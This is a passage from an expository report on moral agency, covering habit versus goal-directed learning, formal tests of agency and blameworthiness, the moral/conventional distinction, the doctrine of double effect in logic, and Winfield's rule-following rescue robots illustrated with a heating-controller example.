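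Their reply also discusses omission schedules, on which an animal loses its reward if it approaches. Animals often approach anyway, because the food attracts them regardless of what approaching achieves. Heyes and Dickinson reject the idea that the animal acts on a mistaken but reasonable belief, because on these schedules rewarding it for staying away brings the approaching back.

A thermostat shows why both criteria are necessary. If the owner turns the dial down to 15 °C when the room is at 18 °C, more heat is no longer wanted, and the thermostat stops the heating immediately. It therefore seems to pass a devaluation test that an overtrained rat fails. But if someone disconnects the heater, the thermostat still switches on once the room has cooled enough, and then stays on indefinitely. It has no record of what its switching does, so it can't detect that the switching no longer has any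 effect.

### Stored values in moral judgement

In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman applied the distinction between the two kinds of learning to moral judgement. He proposed that people assign value both to outcomes, such as a broken nose, and directly to actions, such as hitting. He used this to explain why, when a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, most people accept flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person, but few accept pushing one person in front of it. Both actions kill one person and save five, so thinking about outcomes favours both. But in Cushman's view, pushing somebody also has a strong negative value of its own, which flipping a switch lacks.

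Part of his evidence comes from pretend violence. When people "shot" someone with a fake gun or banged a plastic doll against a table, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion. The reaction was stronger than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements themselves. They knew nobody would get hurt, and if they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have produced a similar reaction. In other studies, people who said they would be upset by performing such actions were also more likely to condemn sacrificing one person for five, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart.

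If Cushman is right, the two-part account is incomplete, because some moral judgement doesn't involve predicting consequences. But stored values for bodily movements alone can't explain all moral judgement either, because people judge harm more severely when it is the means to a goal than when it is a side effect, even though both can involve the same movement. Cushman also points out that the two systems interact. Imagining an action's consequences can change its stored value even if the person never performs it, so a habit of not hitting people may come partly from foresight.

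Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, compared how people learn to protect themselves and others from painful electric shocks. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. In each trial, a participant picked one of two images. Each image led to its usual coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30%. The participant then made a second choice within that zone, which led to a shock or no shock, with probabilities that drifted during the experiment. The shocks were for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others. The experimenters delivered a tenth of the shocks.

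The unusual transitions reveal how someone is choosing. Suppose an image that usually leads to the blue zone leads to the yellow zone this time, and a shock follows. A model-free learner avoids that image next time, because choosing it ended in pain. A model-based learner picks it again, because it is still the best way of staying out of the yellow zone. Lockwood and colleagues estimated a weight ω for each person:

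value of a choice = ω × model-based value + (1 − ω) × model-free value

The average ω was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting a stranger, so they relied somewhat more on stored values for the stranger. This modest difference, from a small sample, arose mainly because people abandoned a choice more often after it had hurt the stranger than after it had hurt themselves, which doesn't look like indifference. Planning less didn't harm the stranger either, because planning didn't lead to fewer shocks in this version of the task.

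In a newer experiment, planning did increase rewards. Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, had 92 adults choose spaceships that flew to planets with varying rewards. Participants earned an average of 662 points for themselves and 624 for an anonymous other person. They relied less on both planning and stored values when choosing for the other person, and the gap in planning was smaller among people who generally gave more weight to others' interests. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study with rewards found no such gap, so how general the effect is remains uncertain. At least in this task, though, people who were able to plan did less of it when somebody else stood to benefit, so having the ability to foresee consequences, which the two-part account requires, doesn't guarantee that people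 will use it.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency in machines that extends the logic of contingency degradation. Something is an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. By this criterion, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

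Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

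Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They describe a system by a set of variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and pair each variable with a "mechanism" that specifies how it depends on the others. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system adapt and checks whether its decision rule has changed. To distinguish a goal from a means, the experimenter cuts the connection between them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting its choice to changes in the ice. This partly answers Taylor's worry that nobody can identify a machine's goal without bringing in human purposes. People still choose the variables, however, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on that choice.

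Changes in a system's choices can also show what it has learned about its surroundings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* gives a procedure that mixes two interventions in varying proportions, finds the points at which the best decision switches, and uses them to work out the probabilities that connect causes and effects. For example, if the mouse changes direction just when the cheese becomes more likely to be on the left than on the right, its choices carry information about where the cheese usually is.

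Kenton and colleagues also apply their criterion to a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. In the example of the cold room, switching on the cooler would lower the temperature by 3 degrees an hour. The thermostat switches it on at 18.0 °C, and an hour later the room is at 13.2 °C. The thermostat leaves it on, and the room cools towards −30 °C. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent by this criterion. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, a program whose training has finished and whose policy no longer changes generally isn't an agent, but the program together with its training process is.

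As with Dretske's electrician, explaining the thermostat's behaviour leads back to a person. This suggests that the designer is to blame when a simple device does damage, because only the designer could have responded to information about what the device would do.

The predictive controller is an intermediate case. It will keep predicting that switching on will warm the room until someone changes +3 to −3 in its equation to account for the cooler. It will then leave the cooler off, with no change to the way it chooses. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because they would usually adapt if suitably informed, so the controller has some claim to be an agent too. A controller that corrected its own equation from its readings would have a stronger claim.

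The criterion also distinguishes effects that a system aims at from effects it merely has. Suppose someone alters the building so that drawing heat for the upstairs flat no longer cools the neighbour's. The controller's policy stays exactly the same, which shows that it was never trying to make her cold or to keep her warm. A considerate tenant would use more heat once it did no harm, while a malicious tenant would look for another way to make her cold. Adapting to a change in one's effects on another person is therefore evidence of taking those effects into account, but it doesn't show whether one counts them for or against acting.

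### How much a moral agent must foresee

Someone who did not foresee a harm may still be to blame for it. Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, describes negligence as a failure of planning. A negligent person carries out a plan she should have rejected, and would have rejected if she had thought more carefully about its likely consequences. We call such people thoughtless or careless. Cushman cites a model by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which we judge unintended harm by asking whether the person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so.

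The two-part account can cover negligence if it requires agents to be able to predict consequences, rather than to predict them every time they act. A driver who reverses over a bicycle without looking didn't predict that she would hit it, but she could have. The person whose light switch sets off an explosion has a better excuse, because no reasonable amount of care would have revealed the danger. The predictive controller can't be negligent in this way because its model doesn't include the neighbour, so it could not have predicted any effect on her. Whoever left her out may have been negligent instead.

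The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have no idea what most of the consequences of our actions will be. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Actions that influence who is born, even indirectly, affect all later generations, and we can foresee only a tiny part of these effects. One reply is that the unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out on average, so we can ignore them. Lenman doubted that we are entitled to assume this.

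He was arguing against consequentialism, which holds that those later effects help determine whether sparing the woman was right. The two-part account faces a less serious problem because it concerns what makes someone a moral agent. If it required agents to predict all the consequences of their actions, no one would be a moral agent. It should require only that they can predict the sort of consequences a careful person in their position could foresee, so it needs some standard of care.

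Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put foresight into a formula. They compare the action a that someone took with an alternative a′, and ask how much likelier a made some bad outcome φ:

δ = max(0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the person more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

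Here c is the expected cost of an action to the person, and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger N is, the less the costs matter. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives. The cost term explains why we don't usually blame someone for letting a stranger die when the only way to save him was to die in his place.

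In one example, a person can pull a lever or do nothing. If she does nothing, six people will die. If she pulls the lever, five of them will still die, but the sixth person's probability of dying will be only 0.2. Suppose she does nothing. For the five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so she isn't blameworthy for them. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the cost of pulling the lever is no higher than the cost of doing nothing, her degree of blameworthiness for that death is 0.8. If the cost is 2 units higher and N is 10, the degree is 0.8 × 8/10 = 0.64.

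A high degree of blameworthiness for one outcome doesn't mean the person acted wrongly overall. By this formula, someone in the ordinary trolley case who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a separate definition of intention to distinguish that death from a murder.

The result depends heavily on whose probabilities go into the formula. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not use these people's own estimates. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had if he had read the literature. This seems right, but it means that we have to decide on moral or legal grounds how much someone ought to foresee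 before we can apply the formula.

When many people cause a harm together, judging each person by his justified predictions can leave each with almost no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each justifiably believes that nearly all the others will overfish, his own restraint would make almost no difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is close to zero. The group could have saved the fish, so its degree is close to 1. The same could happen with the shared boiler if every tenant correctly predicted that the others would use up the heat. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent first and then dividing the blame among its members, but they leave open how to divide it.

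## Evaluating predicted outcomes against moral principles

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula measures how much someone is to blame for a bad outcome, but whoever uses it must first decide which outcomes are bad. Similarly, the predictive controller ranks its plans by how close to 20 °C it predicts they will keep the temperature, but that target is set on a dial. Under the two-part account, a moral agent ranks outcomes by moral principles instead, so the account needs a way to distinguish a moral principle from just another set point.

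The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two opposites of "moral", namely "immoral" and "non-moral". A slaveholder's belief that some people are born to serve others is immoral, but it is still a moral belief, unlike a belief about etiquette or good business. The two-part account of moral agency depends on the contrast between moral and non-moral, since the slaveholder is a moral agent, though a bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, dozens of philosophers tried from the 1950s onwards to say what makes a judgement moral rather than non-moral, but never came close to agreeing.

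### Four marks of a moral principle

A standard can serve other people's interests without being a moral principle. The set point of a hospital incubator's thermostat serves only the baby's interests, but it is the same kind of thing as the set point of a living-room thermostat. The engineer was thinking of the baby, while the device only measures temperature. Concern for others may not even be necessary for a moral principle. The philosopher Kurt Baier held that moral rules must be "for the good of everyone alike", but someone who thinks it wrong to waste her own talents seems to hold a moral principle that is mainly about herself.

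Another suggestion is that generality distinguishes moral principles from other rules. R. M. Hare argued that moral rules must be universalizable, by which he meant that they contain no names and no descriptions that pick out one particular thing. "Keep flat 3 at 20 °C" fails this test, but "Keep every occupied flat at 20 °C" passes, and building that rule into thermostats would not make them moral. The rules of chess also pass, though they are not moral rules. Alasdair MacIntyre denied that moral judgements must always be universalizable. For example, a woman may feel bound to give away half her income without thinking that anyone else must.

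The third candidate is that a moral principle binds us whatever we want. "Don't leave your neighbour to freeze" applies even to someone who would rather be warm. Kant called this kind of instruction a categorical imperative. He called an instruction that applies only to people with a particular want, such as "If you want a warm flat, turn the heating on", a hypothetical imperative. However, Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that rules of etiquette also apply whatever people want. The rule that a formal invitation should get a formal reply applies even to people who don't care about etiquette.

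A moral principle has to be independent of what other people decree as well as of what the agent wants. A thermostat has no preferences that could conflict with its set point, but its owner can change the set point by turning the dial. Nobody can make cruelty right by decree. Gluing the dial in place would make the set point harder to change without giving it the authority of a moral principle.

Finally, we can offer a moral principle to others as a reason. Suppose the frail neighbour comes upstairs and asks why her flat is at 12 °C. Telling her that the controller's set point is 20 °C would explain the cold but not justify it, while telling her that there is a sick baby upstairs would at least give her something to weigh against her own discomfort. But people also cite laws and the rules of games as reasons, so this feature distinguishes moral principles from set points better than from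 other rules.

This report earlier defined a moral principle as a general standard that people take to bind an agent regardless of what the agent wants. That definition combines the second and third candidates. Foot's example shows that it is slightly too wide, because it includes some rules of etiquette, but it still excludes the thermostat's target of 20 °C.

### Acting on the idea of a law

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything in nature works by laws, but only a rational being can act on its idea of laws, that is, on principles. He called this capacity the will. The metals in a thermostat expand according to a law but have no idea of it. A tenant acts on a principle when she thinks that nobody should leave others cold for their own comfort, sees that heating her flat to 20 °C would do this, and therefore turns the heating down. Kant thought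 that deriving actions from principles in this way is the work of reason, and, as Nado, Kelly and Stich note in *Moral Judgment*, he derived all moral requirements from a principle of rationality.

Kant's contrast suggests asking how a rule produces an action. An engineer could wire a heating system so that no flat ever falls below 16 °C, and the system would conform to a rule without containing any statement of it. Programs can now also store such a rule as a sentence and deduce from it which options are open, as people do. A program of this kind is closer to the tenant, though Kant would probably have rejected the comparison, because he thought that a being with a will must regard itself as free.

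Psychologists also distinguish norms from goals and habits. Voiklis and Malle, in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, propose that people who represent an instruction as a norm take into account that enough people in their community follow it and that enough people expect and demand that others follow it. A tenant may make coffee at seven out of habit and have the goal of keeping her flat at 20 °C. Keeping quiet after eleven is a norm for her because she knows that her neighbours do it and would complain if she didn't. A thermostat that keeps the flat at 20 °C has no information about what the neighbours do or what they expect of others.

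Voiklis and Malle place moral and conventional norms on a continuum. Moral norms belong to a hierarchy with abstract principles and values at the top, while a convention can stand alone and regulate a single kind of behaviour. Their account describes shared norms well, but it doesn't fit everyone who acts on a moral principle. For example, an early opponent of slavery in a slaveholding society knew that most people neither followed his principle nor demanded that he follow it.

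### Would it still be wrong if the teacher allowed it?

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel based an experiment on some of the philosophers' candidates. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, held that for children between about two and a half and six, "wrong" means little more than "likely to be punished". Turiel suspected that even young children distinguish morality from convention.

In Turiel's test, a child hears about someone who breaks a rule, for example by hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter asks whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, whether it would be wrong in another school or country, and why. Turiel classified a judgement as moral if the child thought the act wrong regardless of authority and place, and as conventional if the child thought its wrongness depended on both.

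The results clearly favoured Turiel over Kohlberg. By age four, most children said that acts such as hitting would be wrong even without a rule against them, and they usually mentioned the harm. They thought that acts such as chewing gum in class would be fine if the teacher allowed them. Researchers found the same pattern in several countries and religions. The experiments show that small children treat some standards as beyond a teacher's authority to change, but they can't show that the children are right to do so.

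Turiel also claimed that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights. Richard Shweder and his colleagues tested this claim with orthodox Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and with Americans in Chicago. One story was about an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but the Indian participants considered it a serious transgression, and their answers fitted the pattern for moral rules. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation, so they did think it harmful. If that is right, the two groups may have shared a principle about harm and differed only in the consequences they predicted. We therefore can't tell from a verdict alone whether people disagree about an action's consequences or about the principles used to judge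 them.

That reply doesn't cover the judgments about incest in Turiel's own 1991 study with two colleagues. Many American students judged incest wrong in every country and whatever the law said, but they typically appealed to normality, religion or custom rather than to harm.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, looked for the opposite mismatch, in which people excuse harmful acts when an authority allows them. They objected that earlier studies had used only schoolyard harms, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They recruited 1,635 adults online and gave each person one pair of stories from nine sets. In six sets, the two stories differed in whether an authority had prohibited the act. Participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

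| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher's spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Two other sets varied the time or place. Many participants thought whipping a drunken sailor was acceptable 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was small for slavery, with 11% accepting it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

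Kelly and colleagues conclude that many people don't treat rules against harm as independent of authority. The table also supports a more limited conclusion, since in four of the six cases most participants still condemned the act when nobody had prohibited it. Permission can also change the facts being judged. A commando who volunteers for a course in which everyone expects rough interrogations has arguably agreed to them, and a sergeant who defies a ban is disobeying orders as well as hurting people. So someone could apply the same principle to both stories and reach different verdicts. The order of the stories also affected the answers in most sets, and the researchers weren't sure why.

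Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza published a critique of the study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly answered it in *On the Morality of Harm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Turiel's pattern identifies moral judgements. So it would be unwise to decide whether a judgement is moral just by asking whether the person would give it up on an authority's word. But the experiments do show that people can hold a standard and judge that an authority's permission makes no difference to it, which a thermostat can't do.

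### Judging the cold night

Someone who knows which principles are moral still has to apply them to predicted outcomes. Three common methods are adding up the harm, ruling out certain acts, and asking how the harm relates to what the agent is trying to do. The cold night in the building with the shared boiler shows how they differ. The table below gives the temperatures in the owner's and neighbour's flats under each of the three options. Option C also burns the fuel that the owner promised to leave for another tenant.

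Suppose we measure harm in squared degrees below 20 °C. Squaring makes severe cold count for more, so one flat 8 degrees too cold counts twice as much as two flats that are each 4 degrees too cold.

| Option | Owner's flat | Neighbour's flat | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (20 °C and 12 °C) | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| B (17 °C and 17 °C) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| C (20 °C and 20 °C) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the owner's flat counts, A and C tie at 0, and B is worst at 9. If both flats count equally, C is clearly best, and B is much better than A. B would still be better than A if the neighbour's discomfort counted only a fifth as much as the owner's, with a total of 10.8 compared with 12.8 for A.

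The right choice in a single case is poor evidence that a moral standard produced it. A selfish controller could break its tie between A and C by chance, choose C and look considerate. A similar coincidence occurs in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020), which applies four theories to a runaway train that a control system can divert from five people towards one worker. Utilitarianism favours diverting it because fewer people die. Egoism, applied on behalf of the railway company, also favours diverting it, because five deaths would make worse headlines than one. Under the paper's versions of Kant's ethics and divine command theory, the system should leave the train alone.

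The second method checks each option against rules. Suppose the rules are that nobody may be left below 16 °C for someone else's comfort and that people must keep their promises. The first rule excludes A and the second excludes C, so only B remains, although it causes more cold than C.

The predicted temperatures don't show what is wrong with C. If the owner had never made the promise, C would produce the same temperatures and get the same score, but he wouldn't be breaking his word. To distinguish the cases, the evaluator needs to know that he made the promise and be able to describe the act as breaking it.

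A programmer could add a penalty for a broken promise to the total harm. A penalty of 20 would raise C's total above B's 18, while a penalty of 17 would leave it below. But unlike a strict rule, a penalty can be outweighed. Suppose the night is much colder and sharing the ordinary heat would leave both flats at 10 °C. B's total is now 200, so with a penalty of 20 the controller burns the reserve fuel. The strict rule still forbids this, and the first rule doesn't help the neighbour, since nobody is leaving her cold for their own comfort. Many people would say that the owner should break his promise on such a night. A defender of rules can agree and add an exception for emergencies, but then someone has to decide what counts as one.

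### Harm as a side effect

The third method comes from a Catholic tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and not to kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a later version by Joseph Mangan, which permits an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

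1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect isn't the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

The encyclopedia's standard example contrasts a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's will with one who destroys a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. According to the doctrine, the first acts impermissibly even if both kill the same number of people. The second isn't automatically justified, because he must still meet the fourth condition and should keep the harm as small as he can.

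On the cold night, A meets the second and third conditions, because the owner wants a warm flat and doesn't warm it by means of his neighbour being cold. A fails the fourth because, compared with B, it adds three degrees for his comfort but leaves a frail woman's flat five degrees colder. B meets every condition, and C fails the first if breaking a promise is wrong in itself.

A fourth option, D, shows what the third condition adds. The owner draws as much heat as in A, and tonight's temperatures are the same, but he does it so that his neighbour will get cold and complain to the landlord, who will then buy a bigger boiler and keep the whole building warm for years. This reason may even be serious enough to satisfy the fourth condition, but the doctrine forbids D because the owner uses his neighbour's suffering as a means. To tell A from D, an evaluator needs to know the owner's plan as well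 as the consequences of his act.

It can be hard to tell which effects are part of someone's plan. The owner might say that he only needs his neighbour to complain, and that he'd be delighted if she complained without feeling cold. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no clear solution to it. Another difficulty is that people are more likely to call a harm intentional when they disapprove of the act. If someone diverts a trolley onto a man to save a rare wildflower, we may say that he meant to kill the man, though we wouldn't say this if he had done it to save five people. Our view of his intention then depends on our moral verdict, so it can't be the basis for that verdict.

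### Double effect in formal logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated the doctrine into a logic that a computer can use. Their language can state which facts hold at which times, and what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it meets these conditions:

1. The program can't prove from its background knowledge that the agent ought not to perform the action.
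2. The action's net value is greater than a threshold γ. To find this value, the program adds up the values of the facts that the action brings about, subtracts the values of the facts that it ends, and does so for each moment up to a chosen time limit.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect, and the program can't prove that it intends any bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

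The fourth condition needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord delete every statement about the people and things involved in the bad effect, and then check whether the good effect still follows. The harm was a side effect if it does, and a means if it doesn't.

The test cases were the switch and the push in the trolley problem, with two people to save and a third whom either action would kill. Each death has a value of −1, and γ is 0.5. The program takes the duty to save the two people as a premise and derives from it that the agent intends to save them. Both actions pass the first three conditions. The program then removes the third person from the scenario. The switch still saves the two, but the push no longer does, because there is nobody to push in front of the trolley. The program therefore allows the switch and rejects the push.

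The same test separates A from D. Without the neighbour, the owner's flat in A is still warm, but in D nobody complains and no new boiler arrives. The test works less well when the good and bad effects involve the same person. Suppose a drug cures a patient and makes her sick. If we delete every statement about her, the cure no longer follows, so the test seems to count her sickness as a means to the cure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and mention a similar problem with shared objects. They also leave out the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because including it requires difficult reasoning about what might have been. Their formalisation also doesn't handle uncertainty. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, report that the same logic has also been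 used to model virtue ethics and weakness of will.

Someone still has to tell the program about the promise, or burning the reserve fuel will meet the first condition. Intentions raise a similar problem. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Both cars act the same way, but only the car without that intention satisfies the doctrine. Knowing what a system values isn't enough to work out its intentions. Most people would highly value a million dollars but don't intend to win it, because they know they probably can't.

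### Is a harm term just another set point?

A critic can accept all these methods and still doubt that they amount to moral evaluation. The method of adding up harm gives the controller this score to minimise:

J = (T₁ − 20)² + w × (T₂ − 20)²

T₁ is the temperature of the owner's flat, T₂ is the temperature of the neighbour's, and w is the weight given to the neighbour's discomfort. For the controller, the second term is another target of the same kind as the first, and w is another adjustable setting. The term looks moral to us because we know that a frail woman lives downstairs. The rule against letting a flat fall below 16 °C isn't distinctively moral either, since a boiler that shuts down at a certain pressure also follows a strict limit. Rautenbach and Keet describe a machine ethics program of this sort called Jeremy. The user enters how much pleasure each action would bring each person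 and how likely it is to do so, and the program returns the action with the greatest net pleasure. A later program by the same researchers represents duties as whole numbers and adds them up.

Defenders of the two-part account could answer that moral principles conflict in a way that set points don't. When the owner breaks his promise in order to save his neighbour from a dangerous night, the promise still matters. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that in such cases we rightly feel some compunction and owe the other person something to make up for it. Once the controller has minimised J, the outweighed term has no further effect, although an engineer could make the controller record every broken promise and order replacement fuel in the morning. More importantly, the owner can ask whether he struck the right balance, while the controller has no standard by which to judge w.

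A second reply is that moral principles extend to new cases. Suppose the boiler leaks carbon monoxide into the neighbour's flat. The temperature there is exactly 20 °C, so J is 0. A tenant who believes that she shouldn't endanger others for her own comfort will see at once that her principle applies, although she has only used it about heat and noise. Her principle covers anything that harms people, not just the one quantity in the controller's target. This is a real advantage of principles over simple set points, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines, because a program with a broader concept of harm could share it.

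The most convincing reply is that a moral principle can condemn the goal itself. Suppose the owner wants to buy the flat downstairs cheaply and sets the controller to make it cold enough that his neighbour moves out. A controller with a harm term in its score will select the mildest cold that makes her leave. The term penalises her suffering but doesn't remove the aim of driving her out. A decent caretaker given the same instructions would refuse to carry them out.

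The critic can propose another rule, which deletes any goal of harming someone, and the controller would then refuse as well. But that rule would be fixed, and the controller would not object if its owner deleted it. People also take many of their principles from others and can't question all of them at once, but they can question any one of them in light of the rest. Someone who grew up believing that poor people deserve to be cold may give up that belief because it conflicts with a sense of fairness she also learned at home.

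As worded, the two-part account requires only that an agent evaluate the consequences of its actions, which a controller that minimises J arguably does. A defender who wants to exclude the controller must also require that the agent can apply its principles to its own goals and to one another.

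## Robots built to predict harm and apply a rule

In the 2010s the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that come very close to the two-part account. Each robot predicted how its possible actions would affect itself and somebody else, then checked them against a rule about harm. Because these robots were real, unlike the heating controller in the earlier examples, their makers could see what happened when two people needed help at once.

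### Inside the consequence engine

Winfield calls the predicting part a "consequence engine". Its core is a robot simulator, the kind of program that engineers use to try out a robot's code before running it on the real machine. Winfield's idea was to run the simulator as part of the robot while the robot moves around. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a cycle with four steps:

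1. A tracking system gives the simulator the current positions of the robot, the hazards and anyone else nearby.
2. The simulator runs one of the robot's possible next actions, on the assumption that the other person will keep going in a straight line.
3. An evaluator scores how dangerous the outcome would be for the robot and for the other person. The simulator then resets and runs the next action, until it has tried them all.
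4. A set of rules compares the scores and sends the permitted actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which carries one out.

Suppose a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground, and the robot has four possible actions. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, scores danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
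|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

Under the rule, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself if the human is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it must take the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot must go ahead right and bump into her, although it could have stayed safe by standing still. If she had been walking elsewhere and all her scores had been 0, the robot could have turned left or stood still.

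Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) describes the engine as a governor, which rules out bad actions but doesn't control the robot. In the hole example, however, the rule excludes three of the four actions and leaves the controller only one, so the engine in effect determines what the robot does.

The rule gives the human absolute priority. In a later talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) also describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. When the two columns are added, going ahead right does have the lowest total, 8 against 10, 20 and 10, but the two methods can give different results. If the collision would destroy the robot, the total for going ahead right would rise to 14, and a robot that minimised the total would stand still and let the human fall. Under the 2014 rule,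 the robot would still collide with her. That rule would also require the robot to destroy itself to lower her danger from 4 to 3, which few people would demand of a human rescuer.

### Trials with a virtual hole

Winfield and his colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck stood in for the human and could steer around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

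The simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over WiFi. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement, enough to test about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each. In 10 seconds the stand-in would travel 70 centimetres and the ethical robot at most a metre. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. A formula replaced the hand-written table for scoring the actions. It favoured getting closer to the goal and, if the simulation showed someone in danger, more strongly favoured moving towards them.

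In the first trial the ethical robot was alone, and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It avoided the hole in every run. In the second trial the stand-in headed straight for the hole, and the ethical robot left its route, drove into the stand-in's path and then continued to its goal. Winfield and colleagues report that this kept the stand-in out of the hole every time. The ethical robot did not have to hit the stand-in, because the stand-in's own obstacle avoidance made it turn away.

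The third trial added another stand-in, so that two "humans" headed for the hole from the same distance. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Stand-ins rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In the runs where the ethical robot rescued neither stand-in, it had enough time to save one. It started towards one, turned towards the other when the engine recalculated, and lost the time it needed. Winfield calls this dithering. The team attributes the successful runs to chance, because small differences in starting positions and times sometimes made the engine detect one danger before the other.

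Winfield and his colleagues could have programmed a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to decide whom to favour, but a weaker reason to let the robot switch back and forth between them. If neither has a better claim to rescue, tossing a coin and sticking to the result treats both fairly and saves one of them. The failure also matters for the two-part account, because prediction and evaluation both worked. The engine predicted both falls and the rule classed both as bad, but the robot had no way to settle on one rescue and complete it.

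### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) put a similar system into a NAO, a humanoid robot. They based its rules on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Under these laws, a robot must protect humans from harm, obey them, and preserve itself, with each duty taking priority over the ones after it. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws to show that the system could follow a set of priorities, and didn't claim that they were the right laws.

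A second NAO stood in for the human. Two small tables marked possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. About once a second, the ethical robot simulated up to five places it could go: the two tables and three points along the human's predicted path. That was far fewer options than the e-puck's 30 actions. Vanderelst and Winfield cite evidence that people also weigh only two or three strategies at a time.

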